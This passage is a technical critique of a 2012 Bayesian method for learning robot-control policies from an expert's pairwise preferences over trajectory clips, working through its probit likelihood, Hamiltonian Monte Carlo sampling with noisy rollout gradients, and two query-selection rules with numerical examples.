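The preference margin for a pair ξ_i and ξ_j is the difference between the two expected distances in units of the noise scale, and the probit model turns it into a probability:

z = (d(ξ_j, θ) − d(ξ_i, θ)) / σ_r

P(expert prefers ξ_i | θ) = Φ(z)

A smaller distance is better, so the distance of ξ_j comes first. Wirth and colleagues swap the two distances in their survey, which would make the expert prefer the clip further from the target, contrary to their own explanation. The margin has no √2, unlike in Chu and Ghahramani's version, because the model adds one normal error to the whole comparison instead of one to each item. Wilson and colleagues set σ_r = 1 throughout.

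In the mountain car, nearly all of the distance comes from the actions. Suppose the program codes "left" as −1 and "right" as 1, and two clips start at rest near the valley floor, one pushing left for ten steps and the other pushing right. The action terms add up to 20. The state terms add up to less than 0.5, because the car barely moves in ten steps. So for short clips

d(ξ, θ) ≈ 2·Σ (1 − P(aₜ | sₜ, θ))

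which is twice the number of actions in the clip that the candidate policy would be expected to choose differently.

Suppose a car is rolling right at 0.02 and the rocking policy has a weight of 100. A clip that pushes right ten times has an expected distance of about 0.3, and one that pushes left ten times has an expected distance of about 20. With σ_r = 1, the margin is close to 20, and the modelled expert never gets this comparison wrong in practice. If the second clip contains only one push to the left, the margin is about 2 and the expert still picks the better clip 97% of the time. Coding actions as 0 and 1 would halve this margin and lower the expert's accuracy to about 84%, so a seemingly arbitrary choice of coding affects how reliable the modelled expert is.

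### Updating on an answer

The posterior multiplies the prior by one factor per answer:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ Φ(z)^y · (1 − Φ(z))^(1−y)

Here y is 1 if the expert preferred ξ_i and 0 if she preferred ξ_j, and each z depends on θ. Suppose only three policies are possible, each with a prior probability of 1/3. For a given pair of clips, the margin is 1 under policy A, whose behaviour resembles ξ_i, 0 under policy B, whose behaviour is equally far from both clips, and −1 under policy C, whose behaviour resembles ξ_j. The expert prefers ξ_i.

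| Candidate | Margin | Probability of the answer | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.56 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| C | −1 | 0.159 | 0.053 | 0.11 |

The products of the third column and the prior sum to 0.5, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. C loses most of its probability but keeps some, because the expert may have made a mistake. If she prefers the same side on a second pair with the same margins, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.25 and 0.03.

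If the second answer contradicts the first, the probabilities become 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26. They don't return to their starting values because two conflicting answers are evidence for B, the policy under which the clips are equally good and either answer is equally likely. This inference assumes the expert's errors are independent, since the model treats answers as independent given θ. But a person who misjudged one clip would probably misjudge a similar one for the same reason, and the program would then count a single mistake several times.

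### Sliding through the posterior

Wilson and colleagues sample from this posterior with Hybrid Monte Carlo, now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2012) traces the method to a 1987 paper by Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth, which combined Markov chain Monte Carlo with molecular dynamics simulation.

Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, borrow Neal's picture of a hockey puck on frictionless ice of varying height. The puck's position is θ, and the height of the ice is U(θ) = −log P(θ | D), so probable policies lie in the hollows. To propose a new θ, the program gives the puck a random push, with a momentum r drawn from a normal distribution, and lets it slide for a while. The slide consists of many small "leapfrog" steps of size ε:

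r ← r − (ε/2)·∇U(θ)

θ ← θ + ε·r

r ← r − (ε/2)·∇U(θ)

At the end of the slide, the program compares the total energy, H = U(θ) + ½Σr², with its starting value and accepts the new θ with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). If the simulation were exact, it would conserve energy and the program would accept every proposal. The test corrects for the error that comes from simulating the slide in discrete steps.

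Before the expert has answered any queries, and with a single parameter, U = θ²/4 and its slope is θ/2. Starting from θ = 1 with r = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the first half-kick lowers r to 0.375, the drift moves θ to 1.19, and the second half-kick lowers r to 0.23. The total energy rises from 0.375 to 0.378, so the program accepts the move with probability 99.7%. In many dimensions, an ordinary random walk would need much shorter steps to reach a similar acceptance rate.

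The acceptance test is correct because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume, as *LazyHMC* (2026) shows in restating the algorithm. Both properties hold when the momentum updates use any fixed function of θ, even an inaccurate gradient. A poor gradient leads to more rejected proposals, but the sampler still targets the posterior if the acceptance test is exact.

### The gradient and its sign

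The slope of the log posterior has a part from the prior and a part from each answer:

∂ log P(θ | D)/∂θ = −(θ − μ)/σ² + Σ λ·∂z/∂θ

If the expert preferred ξ_i, then λ = n(z)/Φ(z), where n is the standard normal density. If she preferred ξ_j, then λ = −n(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). (Wilson and colleagues print the density with variance σ_r², although z is already in units of σ_r, but this makes no difference when σ_r = 1.) For an answer in favour of ξ_i, λ is 0.29 at z = 1, 0.80 at z = 0 and 1.53 at z = −1, so an answer that is unlikely under a candidate policy (z = −1) moves the sampler about five times as hard as one that fits it (z = 1).

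Since z is a difference of expected distances, its slope requires the slope of d. The difficulty is that θ appears only in the probabilities of the runs being averaged. The score-function identity deals with this. Written as a sum over all possible runs,

∂d/∂θ = Σ f(ξ, ξ*) · ∂P(ξ* | θ)/∂θ

Since ∂P = P · ∂log P, this equals

∂d/∂θ = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) · ∂ log P(ξ* | θ)/∂θ ]

The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition terms don't contain θ and drop out, leaving

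∂d/∂θ = E[ f(ξ, ξ*) · Σₜ ∂ log P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)/∂θ ]

The program can estimate this by running the candidate policy N times in the simulator and averaging. Unlike the 2007 sampler of Hoffman and colleagues, it doesn't need to evaluate transition probabilities. For the softmax policy, the gradient of log P(a | s, θ) with respect to the weights of action b is φ(s)·(1 − P(b | s, θ)) if b is the chosen action, and −φ(s)·P(b | s, θ) otherwise.

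Wilson and colleagues print an incorrect minus sign in front of this expectation, in both the derivation and the sampling estimate. Suppose a clip has one step, in which the car pushes right, and the candidate policy pushes right with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The expected distance is 2(1 − p), and its slope in θ is −2p(1 − p). In the identity, a run that pushes right has distance 0 and contributes nothing. A run that pushes left has distance 2, probability 1 − p and a log-probability slope of −p, so it contributes −2p(1 − p), which matches the slope without an extra minus sign. With the printed minus sign, raising the chance of pushing right would appear to increase the policy's distance from a clip that pushes right.

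Code with the misprinted sign would push the sampler away from policies that agree with the expert. An exact acceptance test would reject most of the resulting proposals, which would keep the result correct but make sampling much slower. Since the method learned all four tasks, the code probably had the right sign.

### What one gradient costs

Each gradient takes N rollouts of K steps for every answer so far:

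simulator steps per gradient = N × K × number of queries

The two clips of a query share a start state, so the same rollouts can serve both, but queries with different start states need separate rollouts. Wilson and colleagues give no value for N or for the number of leapfrog steps. If N = 100, with clips of ten steps and 50 answers, one gradient takes 50,000 simulator steps. A proposal with 20 leapfrog steps then takes a million, and 1,000 proposals take a billion. The bicycle task has clips of 300 steps, which multiplies these counts by 30. The program also has to sample again after every answer, with one more query in the sum each time. This much simulation is practical when the simulator is a few lines of arithmetic, but it would be the main obstacle with a detailed physics engine.

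Even a hundred rollouts may not be enough. Suppose a policy pushes left or right by a coin toss at every step, with one parameter for the odds, and the clip always pushes right. For K = 10, the true slope of d is −5, and the estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 1.7. For K = 300, the true slope is −150 and the standard error is about 260, so the estimate would often have the wrong sign. The estimate is this noisy because every rollout contributes its full distance multiplied by a random score, and the distance grows with the clip's length.

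Most of this noise disappears if the program uses the same rollouts for both clips in a pair, because the part of the distance common to both cancels in the margin. For a clip that always pushes right against one that always pushes left, 100 shared rollouts give the slope of the margin to within about 14% at either length. Subtracting the average distance before multiplying by the score has a similar effect. Wilson and colleagues mention neither method, though they may well have used the first, since it is the natural way to write the program.

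### What the noise does to the sampler

Neal's review suggested that approximate trajectories might be worthwhile for many statistical problems. Two years later, Chen and colleagues showed what can go wrong. They considered large datasets, where a program estimates the gradient from a random batch of observations, and modelled the estimate as the true gradient plus normal noise. The noise acts like a random wind on the puck. They proved that the sliding then no longer preserves the target distribution and that the entropy of the samples' distribution keeps growing, so the samples spread out too far.

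In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, the target had two peaks, the step size was 0.1 and the noise variance was 4. Samples from the noisy version differed badly from the target without an acceptance test, but matched it with an exact test. The disturbance is proportional to the step size, so halving the step size halves the disturbance but doubles the work. Chen and colleagues instead add friction, which removes energy at the rate the noise adds it, and prove that this restores the target in continuous time. The friction method requires an estimate of how noisy the gradient is. *Calibration of Quantum Devices via Robust Statistical Methods*, a 2025 physics paper, still describes it as the way to repair noisy dynamics.

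The policy sampler has the disadvantage that it cannot run an exact acceptance test. The test requires the posterior density, which contains d, and the program can only estimate d from rollouts.

Smaller steps won't remove all of the error either. Noise that averages to zero tends to cancel over many small steps, but λ is a curved function of the margin z, so an unbiased error in z becomes a biased error in λ. At a true margin of 1 with a standard error of 0.6, the average pull of an answer is nearly a fifth too strong. In *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, Betancourt (2015) showed that lasting errors like this bend the whole path away from the true one however small the steps are, unless the gradients used along the path average to the true gradient. In his simulations the error grew rapidly with the number of dimensions. He studied batches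 of data, so that growth rate can't be applied to a policy with 100 parameters, but the mechanism is the same.

*Hamiltonian ABC* (2015) is closest to the 2012 sampler's situation because its gradient noise comes from a simulator. It deals with models that can be simulated but whose likelihood cannot be computed, and it reuses random numbers across simulations to steady the gradient. It also drops the acceptance test, and *Gradient-free Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Efficient Kernel Exponential Families* (2015) gives a small example in which the resulting samples are biased.

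*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017), a method for large datasets, suggests a better repair. It alternates between choosing a subset of the data and running a whole trajectory, including the acceptance test, on that subset. The policy sampler could similarly fix the random numbers behind the rollouts for a whole trajectory and then propose new ones. The gradient and the density would again be fixed functions of θ, and the acceptance test would be exact for that density. If the error in each margin is normal with standard deviation s, averaging over the random numbers replaces Φ(z) with Φ(z/√(1 + s²)), so the Monte Carlo error would have the same effect as a slightly less reliable expert. With s = 0.6, the chance of a correct answer at a margin of 1 would fall from 84% to 80%, which seems tolerable.

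It is hard to tell how much any of this affected the 2012 results. Wilson and colleagues draw a large set of samples and keep the one with the highest posterior density, the MAP policy. A set that is too spread out may still contain a good policy. But the densities are also estimates, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates favours policies whose rollouts happened to make their estimates too high. The excess spread matters more for choosing questions, because that choice depends on how uncertain the program is, and a graph of the final policy's return would not reveal it.

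### Units and clip length

The distance adds quantities in different units. In the bicycle task, an action consists of a torque on the handlebars of −1, 0 or 1 and a shift of the rider's weight of −0.02, 0 or 0.02. Without rescaling, turning the handlebars the wrong way adds 2 to the distance for that step, and shifting the rider's weight the wrong way adds 0.04. The bicycle counts as fallen when its lean exceeds π/15, about 0.21, so the difference between upright and fallen adds about a tenth as much as one reversed push on the handlebars. A designer can rescale the variables, but then has to decide how many degrees of lean should count as much as one unit of torque, and choices like this made reward functions hard to write.

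Wirth and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that defining a meaningful distance is hard in many domains and takes a lot of domain knowledge. They also argue that Euclidean distance is hard to use in high-dimensional continuous state spaces, and that a suitable measure may be hard to find when states are not continuous. Camera images illustrate the problem with Euclidean distance, since two pictures of the same scene from slightly different angles can differ in almost every pixel.

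The sum also grows with the length of the clip, while σ_r stays the same. Suppose one clip is closer to the target by 0.1 per step. Over 10 steps the margin is 1, and the modelled expert is right 84% of the time. Over 20 steps she is right 98% of the time. Over 300 steps the margin is 30, and her chance of error is around 10⁻¹⁹⁷. Longer clips don't make real people nearly infallible, and may well make them less accurate as their attention drifts.

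Long clips are therefore risky if a person gives the answers. A single wrong answer at a margin of 30 would lower the likelihood of the true policy so much that it would take about 650 correct answers to bring it level with a policy that gives each answer probability one half. Dividing the margin by the clip length K would make reliability independent of length. If the expert's errors in perceiving each step were independent, the noise would grow with the square root of K, so a margin of 1 at 10 steps would become about 5.5 at 300. Wilson and colleagues used σ_r = 1 for both 10-step and 300-step clips.

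### Similar is not the same as better

Under this model the expert prefers the clip that more closely resembles the target policy's behaviour, even when the other clip is better at the task. Suppose the target policy rides the bicycle with a steady lean of 0.02 radians, one clip shows the bicycle upright, and another shows it leaning by 0.03 in the same direction. The task penalises lean, so the upright clip is better than both the leaning clip and the target. But the leaning clip is closer to the target by 0.01 per step, or 3 over 300 steps, so the modelled expert picks it 99.9% of the time. A person judging which clip shows better riding would choose the upright one, and the program would treat her answer as evidence against the correct θ*.

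Timing causes a similar problem, because the distance compares actions at matching time steps. If a controller balances a pole by alternately pushing left and right, a clip that does the same one step late disagrees with it at every step. Over ten steps, that clip's action distance is 20, the largest possible, while a clip that only pushes left has a distance of 10. The modelled expert would therefore prefer the second clip, even though it lets the pole fall over. A distance that can stretch or shift one clip in time before comparing, such as the dynamic time warping long used in speech recognition, would reduce this problem. The model permits such a distance, but it would add computation to every rollout.

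When the target policy is random, the averaging in d leads the model's expert to favour the clip with the smallest expected distance from the target's runs, even if the target rarely produces that clip. If the target pushes right 70% of the time regardless of the state, a typical ten-step run has seven pushes to the right and three to the left, and its expected distance from the target's other runs is 8.4. A clip with ten pushes to the right has an expected distance of only 6, so the expert prefers it with a probability of 99%, although the target would produce it only about once in 35 runs.

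These mismatches matter less when the target is nearly optimal and nearly deterministic and the clips come from poor policies, because then a clip that resembles the target is usually also better. This was the case for the hand-designed targets of 2012. The simulated expert also answered using the same distance that the program assumed, so the experiments could not have revealed a mismatch between the expert's answers and that assumption.

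### Parameters the answers cannot reach

With 5 actions and 20 features, the bicycle policy has 100 parameters. A softmax policy's behaviour depends only on the differences between the actions' weights, so the expert's answers can determine only 80 independent combinations of them. The other 20 are each feature's average weight across the five actions. For each feature, the derivatives of log P(a | s, θ) with respect to the five actions' weights add up to zero, so the answers contribute nothing to the sampler's gradient in those 20 directions.

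Along these directions, the posterior therefore equals the prior however many answers the program receives, and the variance of an average of five weights stays at 2/5. This does not harm behaviour, and the parameter setting with the highest density always has averages of zero. But it makes the spread of the sampled parameters a poor measure of what the program has left to learn, so it is more sensible to compare what the sampled policies do.

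The likelihood is nearly, but not exactly, flat in other directions. Doubling the rocking policy's weight from 100 to 200 raises its chance of pushing right at a velocity of 0.02 from 98.2% to 99.97%. Few queries could distinguish the two weights, and the posterior favours the smaller one mainly because the prior does.

The redundant version treats all five actions alike. Fixing one action's weights at zero would remove the exact redundancy and leave the sampler 80 dimensions to explore. But if the remaining weights kept independent normal priors, differences between the fixed action and the others would tend to be smaller under the prior than differences among the others.

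## 2012: two rules for choosing the next pair of trajectories

How quickly the expert's answers improve the posterior depends heavily on which clips the program shows her. Someone training a program to sort photographs can choose from an existing collection, but here the program generates the start state and both clips itself. In the mountain car, a start state is two continuous numbers, and ten pushes left or right give 1,024 possible action sequences, or 523,776 different pairs, from every start state. A 300-step bicycle clip with five actions has about 10²¹⁰ possible sequences.

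Wilson and colleagues narrow this space in two ways. First, a designer supplies the start-state distribution, which can leave out useless states, such as those where the bicycle has already crashed, or can be uniform within bounds on each variable. Uniform bounds are easier to write but include odd states. In the mountain car task, one such state is a car just short of the flag, rolling backwards at top speed, which never occurs in an attempt from the valley floor. Second, the program generates each clip by drawing a policy and running it in the simulator, rather than choosing the actions one by one, so the expert sees only behaviour that some candidate policy would produce. Earlier work shows why this is sensible. Freund and colleagues recount that when Baum and Lang let a program construct images of handwritten characters as questions, many contained no recognisable character.

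Wilson and colleagues' two selection rules draw policies from the posterior, while their random baseline draws both policies from the prior and ignores the answers so far.

### Query by Disagreement

The first rule adapts query by committee, and runs as follows:

1. Draw a start state s₀ from the start-state distribution.
2. Draw two policies, θ_i and θ_j, from the posterior.
3. Run each policy several times from s₀ for K steps, and estimate the expected distance between their trajectories, g = E[f(ξ_i, ξ_j)].
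4. If g exceeds a threshold t, run each policy for K steps from s₀ and show the expert the two clips. Otherwise go back to step 1.
5. If a set number of start states has produced no query, use the state and pair of policies with the largest g.

The threshold satisfies Φ(t/σ_r) = 0.95, so t is about 1.645 when σ_r = 1. Wilson and colleagues don't explain the choice, but it fits their response model. Suppose the target policy is deterministic and one clip matches it exactly. That clip has distance 0 and the other has distance f(ξ_i, ξ_j), so if the clips are 1.645 apart the expert picks the matching one 95% of the time. No other target can do better on that pair. By the triangle inequality,

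|d(ξ_j, θ) − d(ξ_i, θ)| ≤ f(ξ_i, ξ_j)

for every θ, so the margin can never exceed the distance between the clips in units of σ_r. If two clips are closer together than t, the expert's answer is less than 95% reliable whatever she has in mind.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that the rule makes queries easier for people to answer. People find it hard to judge between similar trajectories and make more mistakes when they try, so the program should show trajectories that clearly differ. They add that in practice the two policies often came from different modes (separate peaks) of the posterior, so the expert was choosing between two distinct ways to do the task.

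A large distance between two clips makes a reliable answer possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the target alternates between pushing left and right, and the expert compares a clip of ten left pushes with a clip of ten right pushes. The clips are 20 apart, twelve times the threshold, but each differs from the target in five actions, so the margin is zero and she has to guess.

### When the threshold has any effect

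With actions coded as −1 and 1, each action on which two policies differ adds 2 to the distance, and the threshold is 1.645. Two mountain-car policies therefore pass the test if they are expected to differ in more than 0.82 of their ten actions. Two policies that choose actions at random with equal probability differ in five on average, for a distance of 10. The prior favours random policies, so early in learning nearly every pair passes, and the rule in effect uses the first start state and the first two policies it draws.

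The distance adds up over time steps while the threshold stays fixed, so longer clips weaken the test further. Over 300 steps, the threshold is about 0.0055 per step. In the bicycle task, two policies pass if, in an average of two steps out of 300, one turns the handlebars and the other doesn't.

A random policy can even disagree with itself. If a policy pushes right with probability p in every state, two independent runs differ at any given step with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected distance between them is

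g(θ, θ) = 4K·p(1 − p)

With K = 10, a policy's distance from itself exceeds 1.645 whenever p lies between 0.043 and 0.957. The distance is 3.6 for a policy that makes the same choice 90% of the time, and 5.9 over 300 steps for a bicycle policy that turns the handlebars 1% of the time. So the test can't distinguish a pair of different policies from one policy that acts randomly.

This matters most late in learning. Suppose 90% of the posterior lies around one way of driving and 10% around another. Two independent draws come from different groups 18% of the time. If the threshold rejected every pair from the same group, every query would contrast the two ways of driving, but if the policies are random enough that every pair passes, only 18% of queries do.

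One repair is to subtract the policies' distances from themselves:

g(θ_i, θ_j) − ½·g(θ_i, θ_i) − ½·g(θ_j, θ_j)

This quantity is closely related to the energy distance in statistics. For two policies that push right with fixed probabilities p and q, it equals 2K(p − q)², which is zero when the policies are the same. Ten-step clips would then pass only if p and q differed by more than 0.29. The correction needs no extra simulation, because the program already has several runs of each policy.

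*Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018) addresses a similar problem in extending the committee method to answers with many parts. A program might show an expert how it would sort ten animals into groups. Two sorting schemes drawn from the posterior will usually differ in some minor detail even when the program has almost finished learning, so a program that asks whenever they differ will ask far too often. Dasgupta and Tosh instead set the probability of asking to the fraction of details on which the two schemes differ. Ten animals form 45 pairs, so if the schemes disagree about two pairs, the program asks about 4% of the time. Query by Disagreement could similarly use g, divided by its largest possible value, as the probability of a query. Two coin-tossing policies would then produce a query half the time, and a policy that pushes right 95% of the time, paired with itself,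 would produce one about a tenth of the time.

### Disagreement about what?

In the original committee method, the two hypotheses must predict different answers from the expert, so either answer counts against one of them. Query by Disagreement instead compares what the two policies would do. This is usually a good substitute when both policies are nearly deterministic, because each then predicts that the expert will prefer its own trajectory.

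The substitute can fail when policies are random. For example, if one policy pushes right 70% of the time and another always pushes right, their expected distance over ten steps is 6, so the program asks. A typical pair of clips has seven pushes right in one and ten in the other. The expert almost certainly picks the clip with ten under either policy (the earlier calculation showed this for the 70% policy), so her answer tells the program almost nothing about which policy is the target. Subtracting the self-distances doesn't help, because the corrected distance is 1.8, still large enough for the program to ask. A test closer to the original would draw a pair of clips, then two policies, and ask only if the two policies predict different preferences.

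### Expected Belief Change

The second rule does look at the expert's possible answers. The program generates a set of candidate queries, each from a random start state and two policies drawn from the posterior, and asks the one whose answer it expects to change the posterior most. For a candidate query q, the score is

EBC(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, D) · ∫ |P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, q, y)| dθ

where the sum runs over the two possible answers. The integral is the variational distance between the posterior before the answer and after it. It is 0 if nothing changes and approaches 2 if the two distributions hardly overlap. The program doesn't know the answer yet, so it weights the two distances by the probability of each answer under its current beliefs. Wilson and colleagues chose this measure over Lindley's because it is symmetric and compares probabilities directly, where Lindley's compares code lengths.

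Computed literally, the formula would need a fresh posterior for every candidate and every answer. Bayes' rule makes this unnecessary. Writing P(y | D) for the predicted probability of answer y, the new posterior is the old one times a ratio:

P(θ | D, y) = P(θ | D) · P(y | θ) / P(y | D)

Putting this into the integral gives

∫ P(θ | D) · |1 − P(y | θ)/P(y | D)| dθ

The score multiplies this by P(y | D), which cancels the denominator and leaves

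∫ P(θ | D) · |P(y | D) − P(y | θ)| dθ

With only two answers, P(y = 0) is 1 − P(y = 1) on both sides of the minus sign, so both answers contribute the same amount. The whole score is therefore

EBC(q) = 2·Σ p(θ)·|P(y = 1 | θ) − P(y = 1)|

where the sum runs over the sampled policies, p(θ) is each one's share of the posterior, and P(y = 1) is the average prediction. The program has to ask each sampled policy's version of the expert how likely she is to prefer the first clip, and measure how widely those predictions scatter around their mean. The score lies between 0 and 1.

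Wilson and colleagues stop one step earlier, leaving a ratio of normalising constants, z₁/z₂, which they estimate with policies sampled from the prior to avoid further sampling from the posterior. But z₁/z₂ is exactly 1/P(y | D), and they already estimate the predictive probability P(y | D) from posterior samples, as the weight on each answer.

The extra estimate wastes computation, and it can also go badly wrong. It relies on how well random draws from the prior explain all the answers so far. If each of 20 answers halves the share of the prior that still fits, only about one draw in a million fits them all, and one or two lucky draws determine the ratio. Suppose every policy in the posterior gives the first clip a probability of 0.5. The query teaches nothing and its true score is 0. If the lucky draw from the prior happens to predict 0.9, the estimated score is

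0.5·|1 − 0.5/0.9| + 0.5·|1 − 0.5/0.1| = 2.2

which is more than twice the largest score that any query can really have. Wilson and colleagues don't say how many prior samples they drew, so it is hard to know whether this affected their results. Anyone who implements the rule should use the simplified formula.

The predictions P(y = 1 | θ) are estimated from rollouts, and errors in the estimates add scatter that looks like disagreement between policies. For example, suppose every policy in the posterior chooses left or right by coin toss, and the query compares two ten-step clips, one all left and the other all right. The true margin is then zero for every policy. With 100 rollouts per policy, each estimated margin has a standard error of 0.63, and the query scores about 0.36 instead of 0. With 10,000 rollouts, the score falls to 0.04.

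Rollouts also take up most of the computation in Expected Belief Change. With 50 candidate queries, 200 sampled policies, 100 rollouts each and ten steps per rollout, choosing one query takes ten million simulator steps, while Query by Disagreement takes 2,000 for each start state it tests. Wilson and colleagues found Expected Belief Change about ten times slower overall. Several candidates could share a start state and use the same rollouts.

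The program can also choose only from the candidate clips. If the posterior still consists mostly of near-random policies, most of those clips will show aimless jitter. A coin-tossing policy produces ten pushes to the right only once in 1,024 runs on average, so the program may never consider the pairs that contrast most starkly, however informative they would be.

### Three queries compared

Lindley's expected gain is the mutual information between the answer and θ. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gave a practical way to use it months before the 2012 paper. It uses Chu and Ghahramani's probit preference model and the second form of the gain, which is the unpredictability of the answer minus the part that comes from the expert's noise. This form needs only one posterior, while the direct form needs one for every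 candidate and answer. It also avoids estimating the entropy of a distribution over many parameters, which is hard to do from samples without bias. It uses the same predictions as Expected Belief Change, so the two scores take the same amount of computation.

Suppose three policies are equally likely. The table lists the margin under each policy for three candidate queries. The last column gives the variance of the three predictions.

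| Margins | P(first clip preferred) | Expected Belief Change | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.841, 0.500, 0.159 | 0.455 | 0.246 | 0.078 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.579, 0.500, 0.421 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 3, 3, −3 | 0.999, 0.999, 0.001 | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0.221 |

In the first query, the predictions differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.341, 0 and 0.341. The average difference is 0.228, and doubling it gives 0.455, which equals the total change one answer made to the posterior in the earlier example with the same margins.

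The second query shows two similar clips and scores low on every measure, so the program avoids hard comparisons without a separate threshold. The answer to the third query can't distinguish the first two policies, but it almost settles whether the third policy is the right one, and the query scores highest on every measure.

However, shrinking the margins from 1 to 0.2 divides Expected Belief Change by about four and mutual information by about 20. For small margins, Expected Belief Change is proportional to the margin and mutual information to its square. The number of answers needed to tell two policies apart grows with the inverse square of the margin, so mutual information better indicates how many weak questions one strong question is worth.

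Expected Belief Change and mutual information can also rank queries differently, which matters because the program asks the highest-scoring query. Expected Belief Change undervalues a query whose answer can show almost certainly whether the right policy is one of a few candidates. Suppose there are ten equally likely policies. Query A has a margin of 3 under nine of them and −3 under the tenth. Query B has a margin of 0.52 under five and −0.52 under the other five. Expected Belief Change is 0.36 for A and 0.40 for B, so a program using it asks B. Mutual information is 0.46 bits for A and 0.12 for B. The program's chance of naming the right policy is 10% before either query, 20% after A and 14% after B.

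Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this mistake. A query with a score of EBC provides at least EBC²/(2·ln 2) bits, so a score of 0.455 guarantees at least 0.15 bits, and a program with accurate estimates can't give a high score to an uninformative query. Expected Belief Change, like mutual information, also gives zero to a query whose answer is pure noise. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a rule that leaves out the noise term can keep selecting queries where the answers are noisiest.

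The variance column shows the measure behind a method that Dasgupta and Tosh propose for numerical predictions. Their program draws two hypotheses and asks a candidate question with probability proportional to the squared difference between their predictions, so it chooses questions in proportion to the variance. In the ten-policy example, A also scores higher on this measure, 0.090 to 0.039. Applied to trajectory queries, the method would compare the two policies' predictions of the expert's answer and need only two posterior draws for each candidate. It would take about as much computation as Query by Disagreement and avoid its main fault.

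### Query by Disagreement and the committee theorem

Wilson and colleagues prove no bound for either rule. They justify Query by Disagreement by its similarity to query by committee, which has a theoretical guarantee, and Expected Belief Change by the observation that more selective methods often outperform less selective ones. Their remaining evidence is experimental.

The committee theorem of Freund and colleagues requires error-free answers and exact posterior draws, and the 2012 method has neither. The theorem also assumes that the target is drawn from the prior, but Wilson and colleagues designed their targets by hand.

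Two other gaps are harder to close. The theorem assumes that queries come from one fixed distribution. The start states do, but the clips come from the current posterior, so the distribution of queries changes after every answer and the counting argument in the proof no longer works. The theorem also assumes that each query provides a minimum amount of information on average, and the example of the 70% policy shows that a large distance between policies doesn't ensure this.

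Query by Disagreement also drops the part of the original algorithm that decides when to stop. Freund and colleagues' program stops after rejecting a long enough run of inputs in a row. The required length is

(1/ε)·ln(π²(n + 1)²/(3δ))

after n queries, where ε is the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With both at 0.05 and n = 20, the program stops after just over 205 consecutive rejections. Query by Disagreement responds to a run of rejections by asking the best question it has seen, so the expert has to decide when to quit.

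Dasgupta and Tosh showed that the committee idea still works when answers are noisy. Their method multiplies the weight of a hypothesis that contradicts an answer by e^−β instead of eliminating it. They prove that the posterior probability of the target tends to 1 if there are finitely many hypotheses, the prior gives the target some weight, the right answer to every question is more likely than any wrong one by at least a fixed amount λ, and β ≤ λ/2. For an expert who is right 84% of the time, λ is 0.68 and β is at most 0.34, so a contradiction multiplies a hypothesis's weight by no less than 0.71. The probit likelihood would multiply it by 0.19 relative to a hypothesis that fits. The proof therefore covers a learner that changes its weights much less after each answer than the 2012 one does.

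Trajectory queries violate the condition on λ because some pairs of clips are equally far from the target, and the expert is then equally likely to prefer either clip. Requiring a minimum distance between the clips doesn't exclude such pairs, as the alternating target showed. Also, θ is continuous, so every single value has zero prior probability.

Even a valid committee theorem would only bound how often the program mispredicts the answer to a random question. It would not guarantee a policy that performs well, which is what the user wants. If the hand-chosen start states differ from the states the policy reaches during the task, the program can predict most answers correctly and still produce a poor policy.

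### Expected Belief Change and the greedy theorems

Expected Belief Change does have a guarantee in one special case, though Wilson and colleagues don't mention it. With finitely many policies and error-free answers, a question splits the surviving policies into two groups with posterior shares a and 1 − a, and its score is 4a(1 − a). The highest-scoring question is the one closest to an even split, which greedy halving would also choose, so the squared-logarithm bound that Golovin and Krause prove for halving applies. For 1,000 equally likely policies, it allows about 63 times as many questions on average as the best plan. The bound still holds, with a proportionally larger factor, if the program finds only a nearly best question, but searching a random set of candidates doesn't guarantee even that. With continuous θ, the bound is infinite because it depends on the smallest prior probability,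 which is zero.

Mistaken answers remove the equivalence with halving, and the score itself lacks the diminishing returns that the general greedy theorem requires. For two policies with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

EBC = 4p(1 − p)·|P(y = 1 | θ₁) − P(y = 1 | θ₂)|

In the toy case that showed the same defect in Lindley's measure, an answer against the rocking policy raises the next question's score from 0.22 to 0.51. Expected Belief Change also doesn't measure progress. If one answer moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the next moves it back to 0.5, both count as large changes.

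*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes a natural greedy rule for noisy tests that can do arbitrarily badly when tests complement each other, as in the earlier example of two questions that are useless separately and decisive together. The 2012 model assumes independent errors, which rule out that example. Golovin and Krause cite a more encouraging result by Nowak (2009), who gave guarantees for greedy halving when errors are independent each time a question is repeated. Under that assumption, if an expert is right 84% of the time, the majority of five answers to the same question would be right 97% of the time. The 2012 model makes the same assumption, but a person shown the same two clips five times will probably give the same answer each time. Repetition also can't help when the margin is zero.

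The greedy theorems also assume that the goal is to distinguish hypotheses. Golovin, Krause and Ray give an example in which it isn't. Each hypothesis has its own test, as in the earlier case of 1,000 hypotheses with one yes each, but the user needs to know only whether one particular hypothesis is true. One test settles that, but greedy halving may need hundreds because it scores all the tests equally, as does Expected Belief Change. If 999 of 1,000 policies would get the car up the hill, the program may ask hundreds of questions to find out which of them the expert has in mind. It can't group policies by return because it isn't given the reward, but it could group those that behave almost alike.

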